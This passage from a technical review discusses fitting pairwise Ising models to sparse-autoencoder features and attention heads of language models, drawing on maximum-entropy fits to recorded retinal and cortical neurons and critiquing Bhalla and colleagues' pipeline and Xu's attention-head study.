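It is easier to avoid the constraint from the start. A BatchTopK autoencoder keeps the largest n × k feature values across a batch of n inputs, so only the average number of active features is fixed, and individual inputs can have more or fewer. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) notes that this makes the rows of a batch depend on one another during training. At inference, the ranking is replaced by a fixed threshold, which is the smallest positive activation in a batch, averaged over many batches. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research,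 explains that this switch is meant to make an input's features independent of the rest of its batch. An analyst should therefore record the table in inference mode.

A JumpReLU feature has a fixed threshold, so whether it is active depends only on its own input, and nothing limits how many features are active at once. Bhalla and colleagues used TopK codes in their synthetic test, but they fitted couplings to language-model features from a BatchTopK autoencoder. TopK's stricter limit on the number of active features therefore applies only to the synthetic test.

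Strict positivity still fails for JumpReLU codes because most joint states are geometrically impossible. Each feature's threshold defines a flat boundary in activation space, and 32,768 such boundaries in 4,096 dimensions create at most about 2¹⁷⁸¹² regions, far fewer than the 2³²⁷⁶⁸ joint states. This failure is milder than TopK's. For any group of up to 4,096 features with linearly independent encoder directions, every combination of states occurs at some activation vector, though the network may never produce that vector. For the small neighbourhoods of a sparse graph, the bigger concern is probably whether some combinations are too rare to appear in the table.

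### Tokens of one text are not independent

Even with suitable units, a million tokens are not a million independent samples. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) projected a language model's activation at each token onto the space spanned by the preceding activations, and found that a context of 500 tokens explained up to 80% of the variance. Even 500 unrelated vectors would explain some of it, because they span many directions, but the activations also had much more structure than artificial data that the team generated with the same statistics at every position.

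Correlations between activations at tokens a fixed distance apart also depended on the tokens' position in the text, and the number of dimensions needed to describe the activations grew steadily with position. A TopK code allows the same number of active features at every position, so competition between features is probably strongest late in a text. A table that pools all positions also mixes several distributions. Sampling positions at random gives each row the same distribution, but that distribution is still a mixture. Restricting the table to a narrow range of positions removes most of the mixing.

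Individual features differ widely in how long they persist. In *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) trained BatchTopK and Matryoshka autoencoders on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. After a feature fired, the model's activations stayed aligned with that feature's direction for some time. The alignment faded more slowly in ordinary documents than in a control that strung together sentences from different documents, so part of the persistence comes from the document as a whole. They also trained a new type of autoencoder that learns a timescale for each feature, and found that most features had short timescales while a small group had long ones. Their measure of persistence tracks the model's activations, not whether the feature fires again, so it cannot be converted directly into a sample size.

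Statisticians usually express the loss as an effective sample size, the number of independent samples that would give an equally precise average. If a quantity's correlation between tokens t apart is ρᵗ, then n tokens are equivalent to n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ) independent ones. For ρ = 0.9, a million tokens are equivalent to about 53,000. Weak correlations that last through a whole document can cause a similar loss. If each document has 1,000 tokens and any two tokens in the same document have a correlation of 0.01, a million tokens are equivalent to about 91,000 independent ones.

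The effective sample size for a coupling depends on how slowly its contribution to the slope, sⱼ(sᵢ − tanh mᵢ), fluctuates. This contribution fluctuates slowly only if both unit j and the prediction error for unit i do. If the errors for unit i are unrelated from one token to the next, a slow unit j reduces the effective sample size only slightly. This reduction is therefore greatest for pairs of slow features, such as two that follow the topic of a text.

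Dependence between rows does not by itself bias either estimator. The average slope at the true parameters is still zero, so the estimates converge as the number of documents grows. But with an effective sample size of 53,000 instead of a million, the noise in the slopes is about 4.4 times the level used in the formula for λ, so the penalty fails to remove many more false couplings.

### One token per document, or whole documents at a time

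The simplest remedy is to take one randomly chosen token from each document. If the documents are independent, so are the rows. However, this discards most of the tokens. Bhalla and colleagues trained their autoencoders on 500 million tokens in sequences of 4,096, and taking one token from each sequence would leave only about 122,000 rows. Duplicate documents need to be removed first, because they would make the rows dependent again.

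Block resampling keeps all the tokens and corrects the estimate of uncertainty instead:

1. Draw documents at random with replacement until the new dataset has as many documents as the original, and include every row of each one drawn.
2. Refit the couplings, with the same penalty and threshold.
3. Repeat this perhaps 100 times and keep the edges that appear in nearly all the fits.

Because the documents stay whole, each new table has the same dependence between tokens as the original. Resampling single rows would remove this dependence and make the edges look more reliable than they are. For the same reason, all the tokens of a document should go into the same part in cross-validation and in the check from the pseudolikelihood section that compares the graphs from ten parts of the data.

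For a large dictionary, 100 refits may take too much compute, in which case using one token per document is more practical. Neither remedy removes couplings that come from a shared topic, because the topic is a hidden cause, not a link between rows.

### Theory for dependent and poorly mixed samples

Leonardi and Severino proved that a form of pseudolikelihood recovers the graph from dependent rows if the influence of past rows on future ones fades fast enough. Knowing the past may change the probability of any future sequence by at most a fraction of order 1/ℓ^(1+ε), for some ε > 0, where ℓ is the number of rows between the two. Activation samples can meet this condition if the texts are independent and all have the same length, because rows further apart than that length are then independent.

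The theorem has limited practical use. It guarantees that the estimated graph is correct once n is large enough, but it does not specify how large, and it keeps the number of units fixed while n grows. The method also compares all possible graphs, with a penalty that doubles for each extra neighbour of a unit. For ten units, there are 2⁴⁵ graphs, or about 35 trillion.

A second line of theory concerns metastable samples, which come from a process stuck in one part of a distribution, like the 5,000-unit simulation in the section on interaction screening. Jayakumar and colleagues consider reversible processes that change one unit at a time and would sample from the Ising model of interest if run long enough. Let η be the probability that a single update takes a stuck process out of its region. If each update redraws a randomly chosen unit, the average errors in the conditional probabilities,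 summed over all p units, are at most ηp.

From this they derive a guarantee for pseudolikelihood in which every coupling has an error of at most

ε + 4e^(2γ) √((1 + γ)ηp).

More samples reduce ε but not the second term, which arises because the process never leaves the region. For the graph to be correct, the minimum strength α must exceed four times this second term. With 1,000 units, γ = 2 and α = 0.5, that requires fewer than one exit in about nine billion updates. Processes that get badly stuck can meet this requirement, since η often shrinks exponentially as the number of units grows. The guarantee also covers mixtures of several regions in any proportions, but it still assumes independent samples from the stuck distribution. It therefore addresses incomplete coverage but not correlation between rows.

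Gaitonde and colleagues consider meeting that assumption by taking widely spaced samples from one long run. They expect this reduction to be very difficult, because the theory of slowly mixing processes does not yet establish when such samples are available. *The stationarity test* (2026) takes the metastable result as inspiration for learning quantum systems and leaves open whether a quantum version holds.

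TopK codes are the opposite of a metastable region. Kužel and colleagues observe that flipping any one unit in a state with k active units leads outside the allowed set, and that reaching another allowed state takes a second flip. A process that changes one unit at a time would therefore leave the set at its first change, so η is large and the theorem is not useful here.

A collection of documents may not behave like a region of a larger Ising model, but an analyst can test this by fitting the couplings and fields separately to, say, program code and news articles. If the two were regions of the same distribution, with few states on the border between them, the fits would agree up to noise, even for features much more common in one than in the other. If the fits disagree, a single set of pairwise couplings does not describe both kinds of text, and the pooled fit depends on how much of each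 the dataset contains.

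## What fits to recorded biological neurons have shown

Neuroscientists have fitted Ising models to recordings of living neurons since 2006, and no other kind of unit has been studied this way for longer. The table has the same form as for a trained network, except that each row is a time bin, typically 10 to 20 milliseconds long. A cell is active in a bin if it fires at least one electrical pulse, or spike.

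These papers usually use the term "maximum entropy model" because the Ising model is the most random distribution that matches how often each cell fires and how often each pair fires together. Fitting the model to match these rates is equivalent to maximum likelihood, which can be computed exactly for up to about 20 cells and needs simulation beyond that. Most of this work therefore tests the pairwise model, not pseudolikelihood or interaction screening.

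### Small groups of retinal cells

Schneidman, Berry and colleagues (2006), in *Weak pairwise correlations imply strongly correlated network states in a neural population*, recorded 40 ganglion cells, the retina's output neurons, while projecting natural movies onto an isolated salamander retina. In 20-millisecond bins, 90% of the pairs had correlations between −0.02 and 0.1. Treating the cells as independent seems reasonable for most pairs, but it greatly underestimates how often many cells fire together. Ten of the 40 cells fired in the same bin several times a minute, whereas an independent model predicts this once every three weeks.

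The team then studied 250 groups of ten cells. Ten cells have 1,024 joint states, few enough to estimate each probability from an hour of data. The total dependence in a group is the entropy the cells would have if independent, minus their actual entropy. The pairwise model, with 55 parameters, captured about 90% of this dependence. Results were similar for guinea pig retina, and the share exceeded 95% for cultured cortical neurons.

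In *Spin glass models for a network of real neurons*, Tkačik, Schneidman and colleagues (2009) fitted a pairwise model to all 40 cells at once. The recording had 190,000 bins, which they estimate are equivalent to about 70,000 independent samples. Since 40 cells have about 10¹² joint states, too many for the recording to sample, they checked the model against statistics that the fit had not used. About a third of the 9,880 triplets had a three-way correlation clearly different from zero. The model predicted these correlations well, although it overestimated the large ones by about 7%.

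The model predicted silence less accurately, giving a probability of 0.502 that no cell fires in a bin, compared with a measured value of 0.550. A smaller error of the same kind appeared with 20 cells, where the fit was exact, so the simulation was not the cause. Tkačik and colleagues interpret the error as a sign of weak higher-order couplings.

### The small-population objection

Roudi, Nirenberg and Latham (2009), in *Pairwise Maximum Entropy Models for Studying Large Biological Systems*, argue that small groups of rarely firing cells make the pairwise model look good whatever the true couplings are. Let N be the number of cells, q the average probability that a cell fires in a bin, and Δ the share of the total dependence that the pairwise model misses. When Nq is well below 1,

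Δ ≈ c(N − 2)q,

where c depends on the two-way and three-way correlations but not on N or q. Most bins then contain no spikes or one. The fit matches how often each pair fires together, so its errors come mainly from bins with three or more spikes, which are rarer still. Roudi and colleagues put the crossover at N = 1/q. Only groups well above this size can show whether a pairwise model would work for a large population.

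A pairwise model can fit well overall and still miss a three-way interaction. In a hypothetical example, three cells are each active in about 2% of bins, and in 0/1 coding each pair has a coupling of 1, as does the triple. The best pairwise model captures 96% of the total dependence, but it predicts that all three cells will fire together 17 times in 70,000 samples, when they actually do so about 29 times.

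The salamander cells fired in about 2.4% of bins, which puts the crossover at about 42 cells. The groups of ten were far below it, and the group of 40 was close to it. Roudi and colleagues describe a catch-22 in choosing the bin size. Shorter bins lower the percentage of bins with a spike and improve the apparent fit, but they also make successive bins more dependent on each other, and the model leaves out this dependence.

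They also object to an extrapolation in the 2006 paper. Schneidman and colleagues found that total dependence grew roughly as the square of the number of cells, and calculated that it would use up all the entropy at about 200 cells. But the same curve implies that, well below 200 cells, adding a cell lowers the entropy of the group, which is impossible.

Tkačik and colleagues replied that their cells were already interacting too strongly for the low-order approximation behind the objection. With ten cells, couplings calculated from that approximation gave an error about 100 times that of the exact fit. With 40, the combined influence of the other cells on a cell varied by about the size of the cell's own field. The pairwise couplings were therefore more than small corrections, but triple couplings might still have been undetectable, since the average bin contained only about one spike. They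 left it to future experiments to determine whether the model would hold beyond 40 cells.

Strong coupling can also make a pairwise model fit well, as in the XOR networks from the background section. *On the sufficiency of pairwise interactions in maximum entropy models* argues that this happens in many strongly coupled networks, biological or not, but leaves open whether strong coupling explains the neural results.

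### Around 100 retinal cells

In *Sparse low-order interaction network underlies a highly correlated and learnable neural population* (2011), Ganmor, Segev and Schneidman recorded 99 salamander ganglion cells in 20-millisecond bins. The pairwise model gave wrong probabilities for the most common joint states under natural movies, but it fitted well under white noise, a random flicker with no structure in space or time. Because the same fitting method worked for white noise, the failure under natural movies probably reflects real higher-order couplings.

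To find these couplings, the team read them off the frequencies of common states. In 0/1 coding, with all other cells silent, the coupling between cells 1 and 2 is

log [ P(both active) P(neither active) / (P(only 1 active) P(only 2 active)) ].

Higher-order couplings are calculated in the same way, after subtracting the lower-order terms. Counting only states that occurred more than ten times gave a model with hundreds of pairwise and triple couplings, tens of fourth-order couplings and one of fifth order. With 450 parameters, it was already more accurate than the full pairwise model, which had almost 5,000. With all its parameters, the model predicted the frequencies of joint states in another hour of data to within sampling error.

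Some of this sparsity comes from the method, which assigns no coupling to a group of cells that rarely fires together, even if a strong negative coupling is the reason. Ganmor and colleagues acknowledge that they miss couplings tied to rare states, and that their probabilities need not add up to one. Their result is good evidence that a few couplings can predict the common states, but weaker evidence that all other couplings are zero.

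To find out where the higher-order couplings came from, they also showed the retina the same movie many times and shuffled each cell's responses among the repeats, which keeps only the dependence between cells that the movie causes. Shuffling removed most of the higher-order couplings for stimuli with widespread correlations. But in the unshuffled data, more strongly correlated stimuli produced more of these couplings. Both the stimulus and the retinal circuit therefore seem to contribute.

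A later retinal study added a single global term instead of specific triples. Tkačik, Marre and colleagues (2014), in *Searching for Collective Behavior in a Large Network of Sensory Neurons*, recorded up to 120 salamander cells and found that from 40 cells on, the pairwise model needs a term for how many cells are active at once. Their "K-pairwise" model is

log p(s) = constant + Σᵢ hᵢsᵢ + Σᵢ<ⱼ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + V(K),

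where K is the number of active cells. For 120 cells, V adds about 118 parameters to the 7,260 of the pairwise model, and Tkačik and colleagues report that the result gives "an excellent account of the data".

V generalises the penalty on the number of active features from the section on TopK codes and, like that penalty, makes the interaction graph complete. It can contain couplings of every order, but all groups of the same size share the same coupling. A sparse list of triples describes the interactions very differently from a global term like V, but if one of them fits a recording well, that does not rule out the other.

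Both studies support the warning of Roudi and colleagues. A model that fits ten retinal cells well does not fully capture the activity of 100, although a modest extension corrects this.

### Nearby cells in the cortex

In *Sparse coding and high-order correlations in fine-scale cortical networks*, Ohiorhenuan, Mechler and colleagues (2010) recorded groups of three to six cells in the primary visual cortex of anaesthetised macaques. They showed the animals a random checkerboard, chosen because it has no correlations of its own, and divided the recordings into bins of 10 or 14.8 milliseconds. The pairwise model fitted 79 of 80 triplets whose cells were more than 300 microns apart. It failed for 15 of 38 groups within 300 microns, including 10 of the 15 groups with four or more cells.

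By their criterion, a model fails if it loses more than 5 bits per minute, meaning that one minute of data is on average more than 32 times as probable under the observed distribution as under the model. In the three-cell example above, with 10-millisecond bins, the pairwise model loses only about 0.75 bits per minute, so it would pass. The successes at long distances are therefore compatible with triple couplings as strong as the pairwise ones. The failures at short distances are much more informative, because groups this small should favour the pairwise model.

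A tetrode, a bundle of four electrodes that picks up several cells at once, misses spikes that different cells fire less than about 1.2 milliseconds apart. This affects only the nearby cells. Ohiorhenuan and colleagues compensated by raising the counts of joint firing. In 10-millisecond bins, the correction multiplies pair counts by 1.29 and triple counts by 2.14. Since 1.29³ is also about 2.14, it hardly changes the estimated triple coupling. They report that the failures also persist under other checks for spike-sorting errors.

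The pairwise model's failures depended on the stimulus. When the team split the data by the state of the most informative pixel, the model typically fitted better for one state and worse for the other. With natural movies, it failed for 20 of 46 nearby groups and 22 of 481 groups at 600 microns.

Meshulam and Bialek (2024) review two decades of this work in *Statistical mechanics for networks of real neurons*. They describe the pairwise models' predictions as extraordinarily successful "at least in some cases", and conclude from tests on many groups of 100 neurons that success depends on sampling density. Denser sampling could help the pairwise model because it omits fewer cells that could create extra couplings among the recorded ones, but it could also hurt because it includes more close neighbours, for which the model worked less well in the cortex.

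### Predicting one cell from thousands of others

Lynn (2025), in *Direct dependencies between neurons explain activity*, uses the regression that pseudolikelihood is based on. The method adds predictors one at a time instead of using an ℓ1 penalty, each time choosing the one that most reduces uncertainty about the target cell. It stops when the model predicts the target's rate of joint firing with every remaining cell to within two standard deviations.

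The recordings use calcium imaging, which tracks activity through fluorescence. The table gives the median number of predictors and the median share of a cell's entropy that they explain.

| Recording | Cells | Bin | Predictors | Entropy explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse hippocampus | 1,485 | 0.03 s | 214 | over 90% |
| Mouse visual cortex, natural images | 11,445 | 0.67 s | 108 | 91% |
| *C. elegans* (roundworm), nearly whole brain | 128 | 0.59 s | 5 | 62% |

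This is the best answer so far to the concern about small populations. If a model without products of predictors explains 90% of a cell's entropy, at most 10% is left for triple couplings, time delays and unrecorded causes combined. Lynn also finds that the hippocampal models predict 99.85% of three-way joint firing rates within two standard deviations.

The miss rate of 0.15% suggests that the test is lenient, since even a perfect model should miss about 5% of the time if the errors are Gaussian and correctly sized. The rate is probably this low because most triplets fire together too rarely for a precise comparison. The number of predictors also depends on the length of the recording, because a longer recording would shrink the error bars and lead the method to add more predictors.

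In an Ising model, the regressions for cells i and j estimate the same coupling between them, but Lynn finds that the two fitted weights differ significantly. The greedy search may have picked different predictors for the two cells, or the joint distribution may not be a pairwise Ising model. Good predictions of each cell separately cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### The size of the couplings and their relation to anatomy

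Couplings in the retina were both positive and negative, and often strong. In one group of ten cells, Schneidman and colleagues found that two cells had a coupling of only −0.02 but a correlation of 0.11, because both were strongly coupled to a third cell (0.52 and 0.70). In about 40% of triangles, the product of the three couplings was negative, so no joint state could satisfy all three.

In *Ising models for networks of real neurons*, Tkačik, Schneidman and colleagues (2006) built synthetic networks of 120 cells with firing rates and correlations drawn from the measured ones. The couplings had a mean of −0.016 and a standard deviation of 0.61, so the absolute values of one cell's 119 couplings add up to about 58 before counting the field. If the width γ is 58, the factor e^(8γ) in the pseudolikelihood guarantee is about 10²⁰¹.

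Width greatly overstates the difficulty here, as it does for other units with many couplings. If the other cells fired independently in 2.4% of bins, their combined influence on one cell would have a standard deviation of only about 2.

Lynn's results also imply strong couplings. If a cell is active in 2% of bins and the other cells explain 90% of its entropy, the width must be at least 3, by the bound on predictability from the background section.

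These fits provide less evidence about sparsity. Schneidman and Tkačik and their colleagues fitted a coupling to every pair without a penalty, so their graphs are complete by construction. The sparse graphs come from Ganmor and colleagues and from Lynn, whose methods leave out couplings the data do not clearly require.

The link to anatomy is real but loose:

- In the retina, Ganmor and colleagues found that pairwise couplings were mostly positive and weakened with distance, faster than the correlations in the movie did. Higher-order couplings also weakened with distance and were mostly negative among nearby cells.
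- In simulated networks, *Dynamical and Coupling Structure of Pulse-Coupled Networks in Maximum Entropy Analysis* shows that sparse wiring makes many of the fitted couplings vanish.
- For the visual cortex of monkeys and mice, *Uncovering hidden network architecture from spiking activities* attributes strong negative triple couplings to excitatory inputs that pairs of cells share, not to shared inhibition.
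- Lynn's weights resemble synapses in being sparse, directed and evenly split between positive and negative, with a few very strong ones.

None of these findings identifies individual synapses, and Lynn leaves the comparison with measured wiring to future work.

### What could carry over to artificial units

The small-population objection also applies to learned features. In a dictionary of 32,768 features with 64 active per input, the average feature is active on 0.2% of inputs, which puts the crossover at 512 features. A good pairwise fit to 100 typical features would therefore be weak evidence against higher-order couplings. Features have no time bin to adjust, but enlarging the dictionary while keeping the same number active makes each feature rarer on average and raises the crossover. The full dictionary, with 64 features active at once, is far above the crossover.

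Recordings miss most of the cells in a brain, whereas an analyst can read every unit of a trained network and collect millions of samples. Yet when Tkačik and colleagues calculated the effect of removing ten of 20 retinal cells from a fitted model, the resulting triple couplings were only about a tenth the size of the pairwise ones, because a rarely active cell has little chance to influence the others. Omitting a few rare features from a table should therefore be fairly harmless, though the effects of omitting thousands could add up.

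Ganmor and colleagues' method transfers only to small tables. They expected that with many more than 100 neurons, no joint state would occur twice. For 1,000 randomly chosen features from the dictionary above, the all-inactive state would still make up about 14% of rows if features were independent. But a typical pair would be the only two active features in about one of every two million rows, so the method would detect only pairs whose features occur together far more often than chance.

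Their shuffling test has no counterpart in a deterministic network, because repeating an input gives the same activations. The comparison between natural movies and white noise is easier to adapt: the same units can be fitted on ordinary text and on random sequences of tokens. A triple coupling that appears only on ordinary text probably reflects patterns in the text rather than something the network produces for every input.

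## Pairwise Ising fits to sparse-autoencoder features

In April 2026, Bhalla and colleagues fitted a pairwise Ising model to binarised features of a language model. They then clustered the features by coupling strength to find groups that jointly represent one concept.

### Curved concepts and three ways to represent them

An SAE describes activations with straight directions, but many concepts trace curves. The team gave Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta, sentences that differed mainly in one quantity, such as a date or a temperature, and recorded the activations at layer 19. Days of the week formed a circle, years a helix and colours a curved surface. The team calls these shapes manifolds. Moving the activation along a manifold, for instance from Wednesday to Thursday, smoothly changed the model's predictions.

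A group of features can represent a manifold in three ways, each with its own pattern of couplings:

- In capture, a small fixed group is active at every point of the manifold, and the strengths of its features give the position. The features fire together, so their couplings are positive.
- In shattering, each feature covers one stretch of the manifold and is silent elsewhere. The couplings are strongly negative.
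- In dilution, several features are active at each point, and the set changes gradually along the manifold. Features that cover the same stretch have positive couplings, and features that cover different stretches have negative ones.

Bhalla and colleagues define the signed cohesion ρ of a group of features as the average sign of the couplings across all its pairs. A group captures a manifold if ρ ≥ τ and the group has about as many features as the manifold spans dimensions. A much larger group counts as shattered if ρ ≤ −τ and as diluted if ρ lies between −τ and τ. The definition allows any τ above 0 and up to 1, and the choice can change a group's classification. Suppose 12 features form four trios, and each trio fires together on its own quarter of the manifold. Of the 66 pairs, 12 have positive couplings and 54 have negative ones, so ρ = −0.64. The group is shattered for τ = 0.5 and diluted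 for τ = 0.7.

A regular code can also produce couplings of mixed sign, although the paper describes dilution as lacking any coherent organising principle. Most of the team's SAEs had features for the last digit of a year and others for its decade. An idealised code for 200 years would have ten digit features and 20 decade features. Two digit features never fire together, and neither do two decade features, so the 235 couplings within the two groups are negative. A digit feature never fires without a decade feature, so the 200 couplings between the groups are positive. The signed cohesion is −0.08, which counts as dilution for almost any τ.

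Negative couplings don't prove that a concept is curved, either. Feature values cannot be negative, so even a straight line centred on zero needs two features pointing in opposite directions, one for each half. These two features never need to fire together. For the same reason, two features cannot capture a circle centred on zero. The paper's capture theorem avoids this problem by assuming an idealised encoder whose values can be negative.

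### The pipeline

The procedure has five steps:

1. Binarise the features by cutting their values at zero.
2. Maximise the pseudolikelihood of all features jointly with L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser that estimates curvature from recent slopes. The optimiser adjusts a matrix W and sets J = (W + Wᵀ)/2, which keeps the couplings symmetric throughout.
3. Choose the penalty with the extended Bayesian information criterion (EBIC), at a parameter of 0.5.
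4. Cluster the features with the Louvain algorithm, using the absolute values of the couplings. Louvain looks for groups whose internal couplings are stronger than each feature's total coupling strength would lead one to expect. Taking absolute values lets it find shattered groups as well as captured ones.
5. Check each group for a spectral gap. If a few principal components explain most of the variation in the features' strengths and the rest explain very little, the group probably traces a low-dimensional shape.

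For the third step, the team followed IsingFit, a 2014 procedure for binary data. IsingFit uses an ℓ1 penalty, and the EBIC depends on the number of couplings that the penalty leaves non-zero. Standard L-BFGS assumes a smooth objective and rarely returns exact zeros. The paper does not explain how the team combined L-BFGS with IsingFit.

With its parameter set to 0.5, the EBIC in IsingFit is −2 times the log pseudolikelihood plus a penalty of log n + log(p − 1) for each non-zero coupling. Lower values are better, so a coupling is worth including only if it raises the log pseudolikelihood by at least half the penalty. For n = 1,000,000 samples and p = 32,768 features, the required increase is about 12.1.

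Positive couplings between rare features meet this requirement much more easily than negative ones. Two independent features that each fire on 0.2% of tokens would fire together about four times in a million tokens. If they fire together 13 times, a positive coupling is worth including. If they never fire together, a negative coupling raises the log pseudolikelihood by only about 7.6, which is too little to meet the criterion. Meeting it would require about 1.6 million independent tokens, or 190 million for features ten times rarer. Leaving out negative couplings also moves ρ towards zero, so a shattered group can look like a diluted one.

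A more general feature in the table can make up for this. Suppose seven such features each fire on a different day of the week, and an eighth fires on every mention of any day of the week. If two of the seven were independent within those mentions, they would fire together about 280 times in a million tokens, so it would be obvious if they never did.

### The synthetic test

To test the pipeline on data with a known answer, the team built 48 manifolds, six variants each of eight shapes such as circles, spheres, tori and Möbius strips. They rescaled the manifolds to the same size and placed each in a random orientation in a 128-dimensional space. Each sample summed one point from each of four randomly chosen manifolds, plus very slight noise. The team trained TopK autoencoders with 512 features on 2 million samples, at nine settings from 3 to 25 active features, and evaluated them on another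 million.

With about 8 to 16 active features, the coupling matrix had clean blocks matching the true manifolds. With fewer, the autoencoder shared features among manifolds and the blocks were weak. With more, it spread each manifold over so many redundant features that the blocks broke up. The groups the pipeline found decoded into recognisable versions of the original shapes.

The range of 8 to 16 makes sense, because the shapes span 2.6 dimensions on average and four of them need about ten directions. However, a separate measure of capture, which tests how well a manifold can be reconstructed from about as many features as it has dimensions, peaked near four active features. The couplings were therefore not clearest where capture was best.

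This test is easier than analyzing a language model in two ways. The team chose the four manifolds in each sample uniformly at random, so no two concepts systematically appeared together. The test therefore doesn't measure whether an Ising model can distinguish such co-occurrence from joint representation, which was a main reason for using one. The 48 manifolds also span 126 dimensions in total, which just fits within the 128 available. By the paper's definition, superposition begins only when the total exceeds the available dimensions, as researchers generally expect it does in language models.

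### The test on Llama

For the language model, the team used a BatchTopK autoencoder with 32,768 features, of which 64 were active per token on average. It explained about 86% of the variance in the activations.

They first compared five ways of measuring how closely two features are related. For colours, days and temperature, they took the three features that best represented each concept according to labelled data. A good measure should give high values within each trio and low values between trios. Ising couplings and conditional co-activation, the probability that one feature is active given that the other is, separated the trios most clearly. Pointwise mutual information separated them less clearly. The similarity of the features' decoder directions and the correlation of their strengths failed to separate them.

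Nine features have only nine pairs within trios and 27 between them, and the team judged the result visually. The comparison gives no reason to prefer Ising couplings to conditional co-activation, which requires no fitting. It also provides little evidence about shattering. Conditional co-activation is close to zero for features that exclude each other, so its success suggests that the chosen features tend to fire together. A signed coupling would have an advantage in a group whose features never fire together.

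The full pipeline then grouped features without labels. It recovered three of the nine concepts with labelled data (temperature, colours and political bias) as separate communities. It also found a group nobody had looked for, which tracks the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. The team had tested known manifolds such as temperature by pushing activations along them, but the paper describes no such experiment for the new one. The new group is a good hypothesis about what the model represents, but nothing yet shows that the model uses it.

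The evidence that real SAEs are diluted comes mostly from other measurements. Reconstructions of the known manifolds kept improving as the team added features well beyond the number of dimensions each manifold spans. Individual features responded to overlapping stretches of a manifold, and many had mixed selectivity. The paper also reports that couplings within groups had mixed signs, but it gives no values of ρ. According to the paper, capture and shattering produce clear communities in the absolute couplings but dilution does not, so the pipeline needs the spectral-gap check. Real SAEs therefore seem to be in the regime where the clustering works least well.

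For Llama, the paper does not report how many features and tokens the fit used, how large the couplings were or how many neighbours each feature had. It also does not report how well the model predicted held-out data or how often three features fire together. Without these numbers, the result supports the claim that couplings can help find related features, but it does not show that a pairwise model describes the features' joint distribution or that the fit recovered the right graph.

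Bhalla and colleagues are also cautious, calling recovery after training "possible but unreliable" because features with mixed selectivity blur the pattern of co-activation. Most of them work at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* expresses doubt that processing SAE directions after training is the most efficient approach. A later Goodfire post introduces block-sparse featurizers, which learn groups of directions during training. On synthetic data with known manifolds, they recovered the manifolds' shapes better than a standard SAE did, even when the SAE could use its best directions for each manifold.

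### What Proposition 1 leaves out

The paper's Proposition 1 assumes positivity and equates the pairwise Ising form with the property that the coupling between two features is zero exactly when they are conditionally independent given all the others. A code of fixed size violates positivity. Positivity also does not guarantee this property, because a positive distribution can have higher-order couplings. In the parity example with K = 0.5, every pairwise coupling is zero, but units 1 and 2 have a correlation of 0.46 when unit 3 is active and −0.46 when it is not.

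Higher-order couplings are likely in the situation the pipeline is meant to detect. Suppose a concept is present in 5% of tokens, and three features respond to it, each firing independently with probability 0.9 when the concept is present and 0.001 when it is absent. The concept is not in the table, so it acts as a hidden cause. The three features have pairwise couplings of about 1.1 and a triple coupling of about −0.8.

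The maximum-likelihood pairwise model for these features also has couplings of about 1.1, so a clustering algorithm would group them correctly. But the model predicts that exactly two of the three fire on 0.4% of tokens, when the true figure is 1.2%, and that all three fire on 3.9%, when the true figure is 3.6%. A pairwise fit can therefore identify the right group but be wrong about how its members interact.

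### An Ising model of attention heads

Only one other Ising fit to a trained network's activations seems to have appeared by December 2026. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (Xu, 2026) adapted the method of Bhalla and colleagues to attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, in three language models with 128 to 256 heads each. No published study seems to have applied interaction screening to such data.

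Xu recorded each attention head's largest attention weight on 2,000 examples and binarized it at that head's median, so every head is active half the time. Xu then fitted couplings by pseudolikelihood and clustered the heads by absolute coupling. In the clearest case, a group of five heads in the first layer of OLMo 1B had an average absolute coupling of 0.336 inside the group, compared with 0.058 outside it. All ten couplings inside the group were positive.

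The fit had almost no penalty, so weak couplings are hard to tell from noise. Even if the heads were independent, fitting 2,000 examples would give couplings with an average absolute value of about 0.02, or 0.04 if Xu did not halve the regression coefficients. The strong couplings inside the group are clearly larger than this, but the couplings outside it may be largely noise.

Unlike Bhalla and colleagues, Xu tested whether the groups matter to the network by switching them off and comparing the damage with that from switching off five random sets of heads. The groups caused more damage than the random sets in both OLMo 1B and a second model, Pythia 1B, on artificial and natural text. The effect was clearest in OLMo on natural text, where removing ten heads cut next-token prediction accuracy from 28% to 10%. Removing the random sets slightly lowered the loss, the measure of prediction error.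 The effects were weaker on artificial text, about two standard deviations from the random sets.

A group that is no different from the five random sets still has a one-in-six chance of passing by doing more damage than all of them. On natural text the groups came from the first few layers, and Xu does not mention matching the random sets by layer, so some of the damage may be due to the groups' position in the network. Xu also used known types of heads to choose the number of clusters and the group to test, so the selection was not fully unsupervised.

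The third model, OLMoE, is a mixture of experts, which sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks. On natural text, the pooled fit produced groups that matched the known types of heads no better than chance. Xu then split the examples into four sets by their route through the network and fitted each separately. The groups from one set matched the known types better than those from any of ten random splits. But a statistically real group can still hurt the model's predictions. Removing the 22 heads of the best group improved predictions, and improved them even more on examples outside that set.

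Two other results count against relying on a single Ising fit. Groups from artificial and natural text in the same model agreed only weakly. In OLMo and Pythia, mutual information, a pairwise measure that ignores all other heads, matched known head types about twice as well as the Ising couplings did. Xu suggests that the median cut may explain this, because it removes the always-active units that conditioning helps with. Estimation noise may also contribute, since each regression had up to 255 predictors and only 2,000 examples. Xu makes no claim about SAE features, which activate much less often and may behave differently.

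### Related methods that do not fit couplings to activations

Several other papers group units by co-activation without conditioning on the rest of the network. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) joins the 1% of SAE feature pairs with the highest normalised mutual information and finds 814 clusters. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) joins binarised features whose correlation exceeds 0.35. It finds four clusters that track a car's intended route and speed, although the method uses neither. These results show that co-activation alone can find meaningful groups, so an Ising fit has to find better ones to justify the extra computation.

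Two other papers apply Ising models to neural networks, but neither models which neurons or features are active together. *A Spin Glass Characterization of Neural Networks* (2025) derives the couplings from a network's weights instead of estimating them from samples. *Data-driven effective model shows a liquid-like deep learning* (2020) uses pseudolikelihood, but its units are the weights of a small network, and each sample is a different trained version of that network.

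### Checks for a fit to activations

The easiest check is to test the pairwise model on held-out documents, where it should predict each feature better than the feature's firing rate alone does. It should also beat a model that uses only the feature's strongest partners by mutual information, because that measure did well on attention heads.

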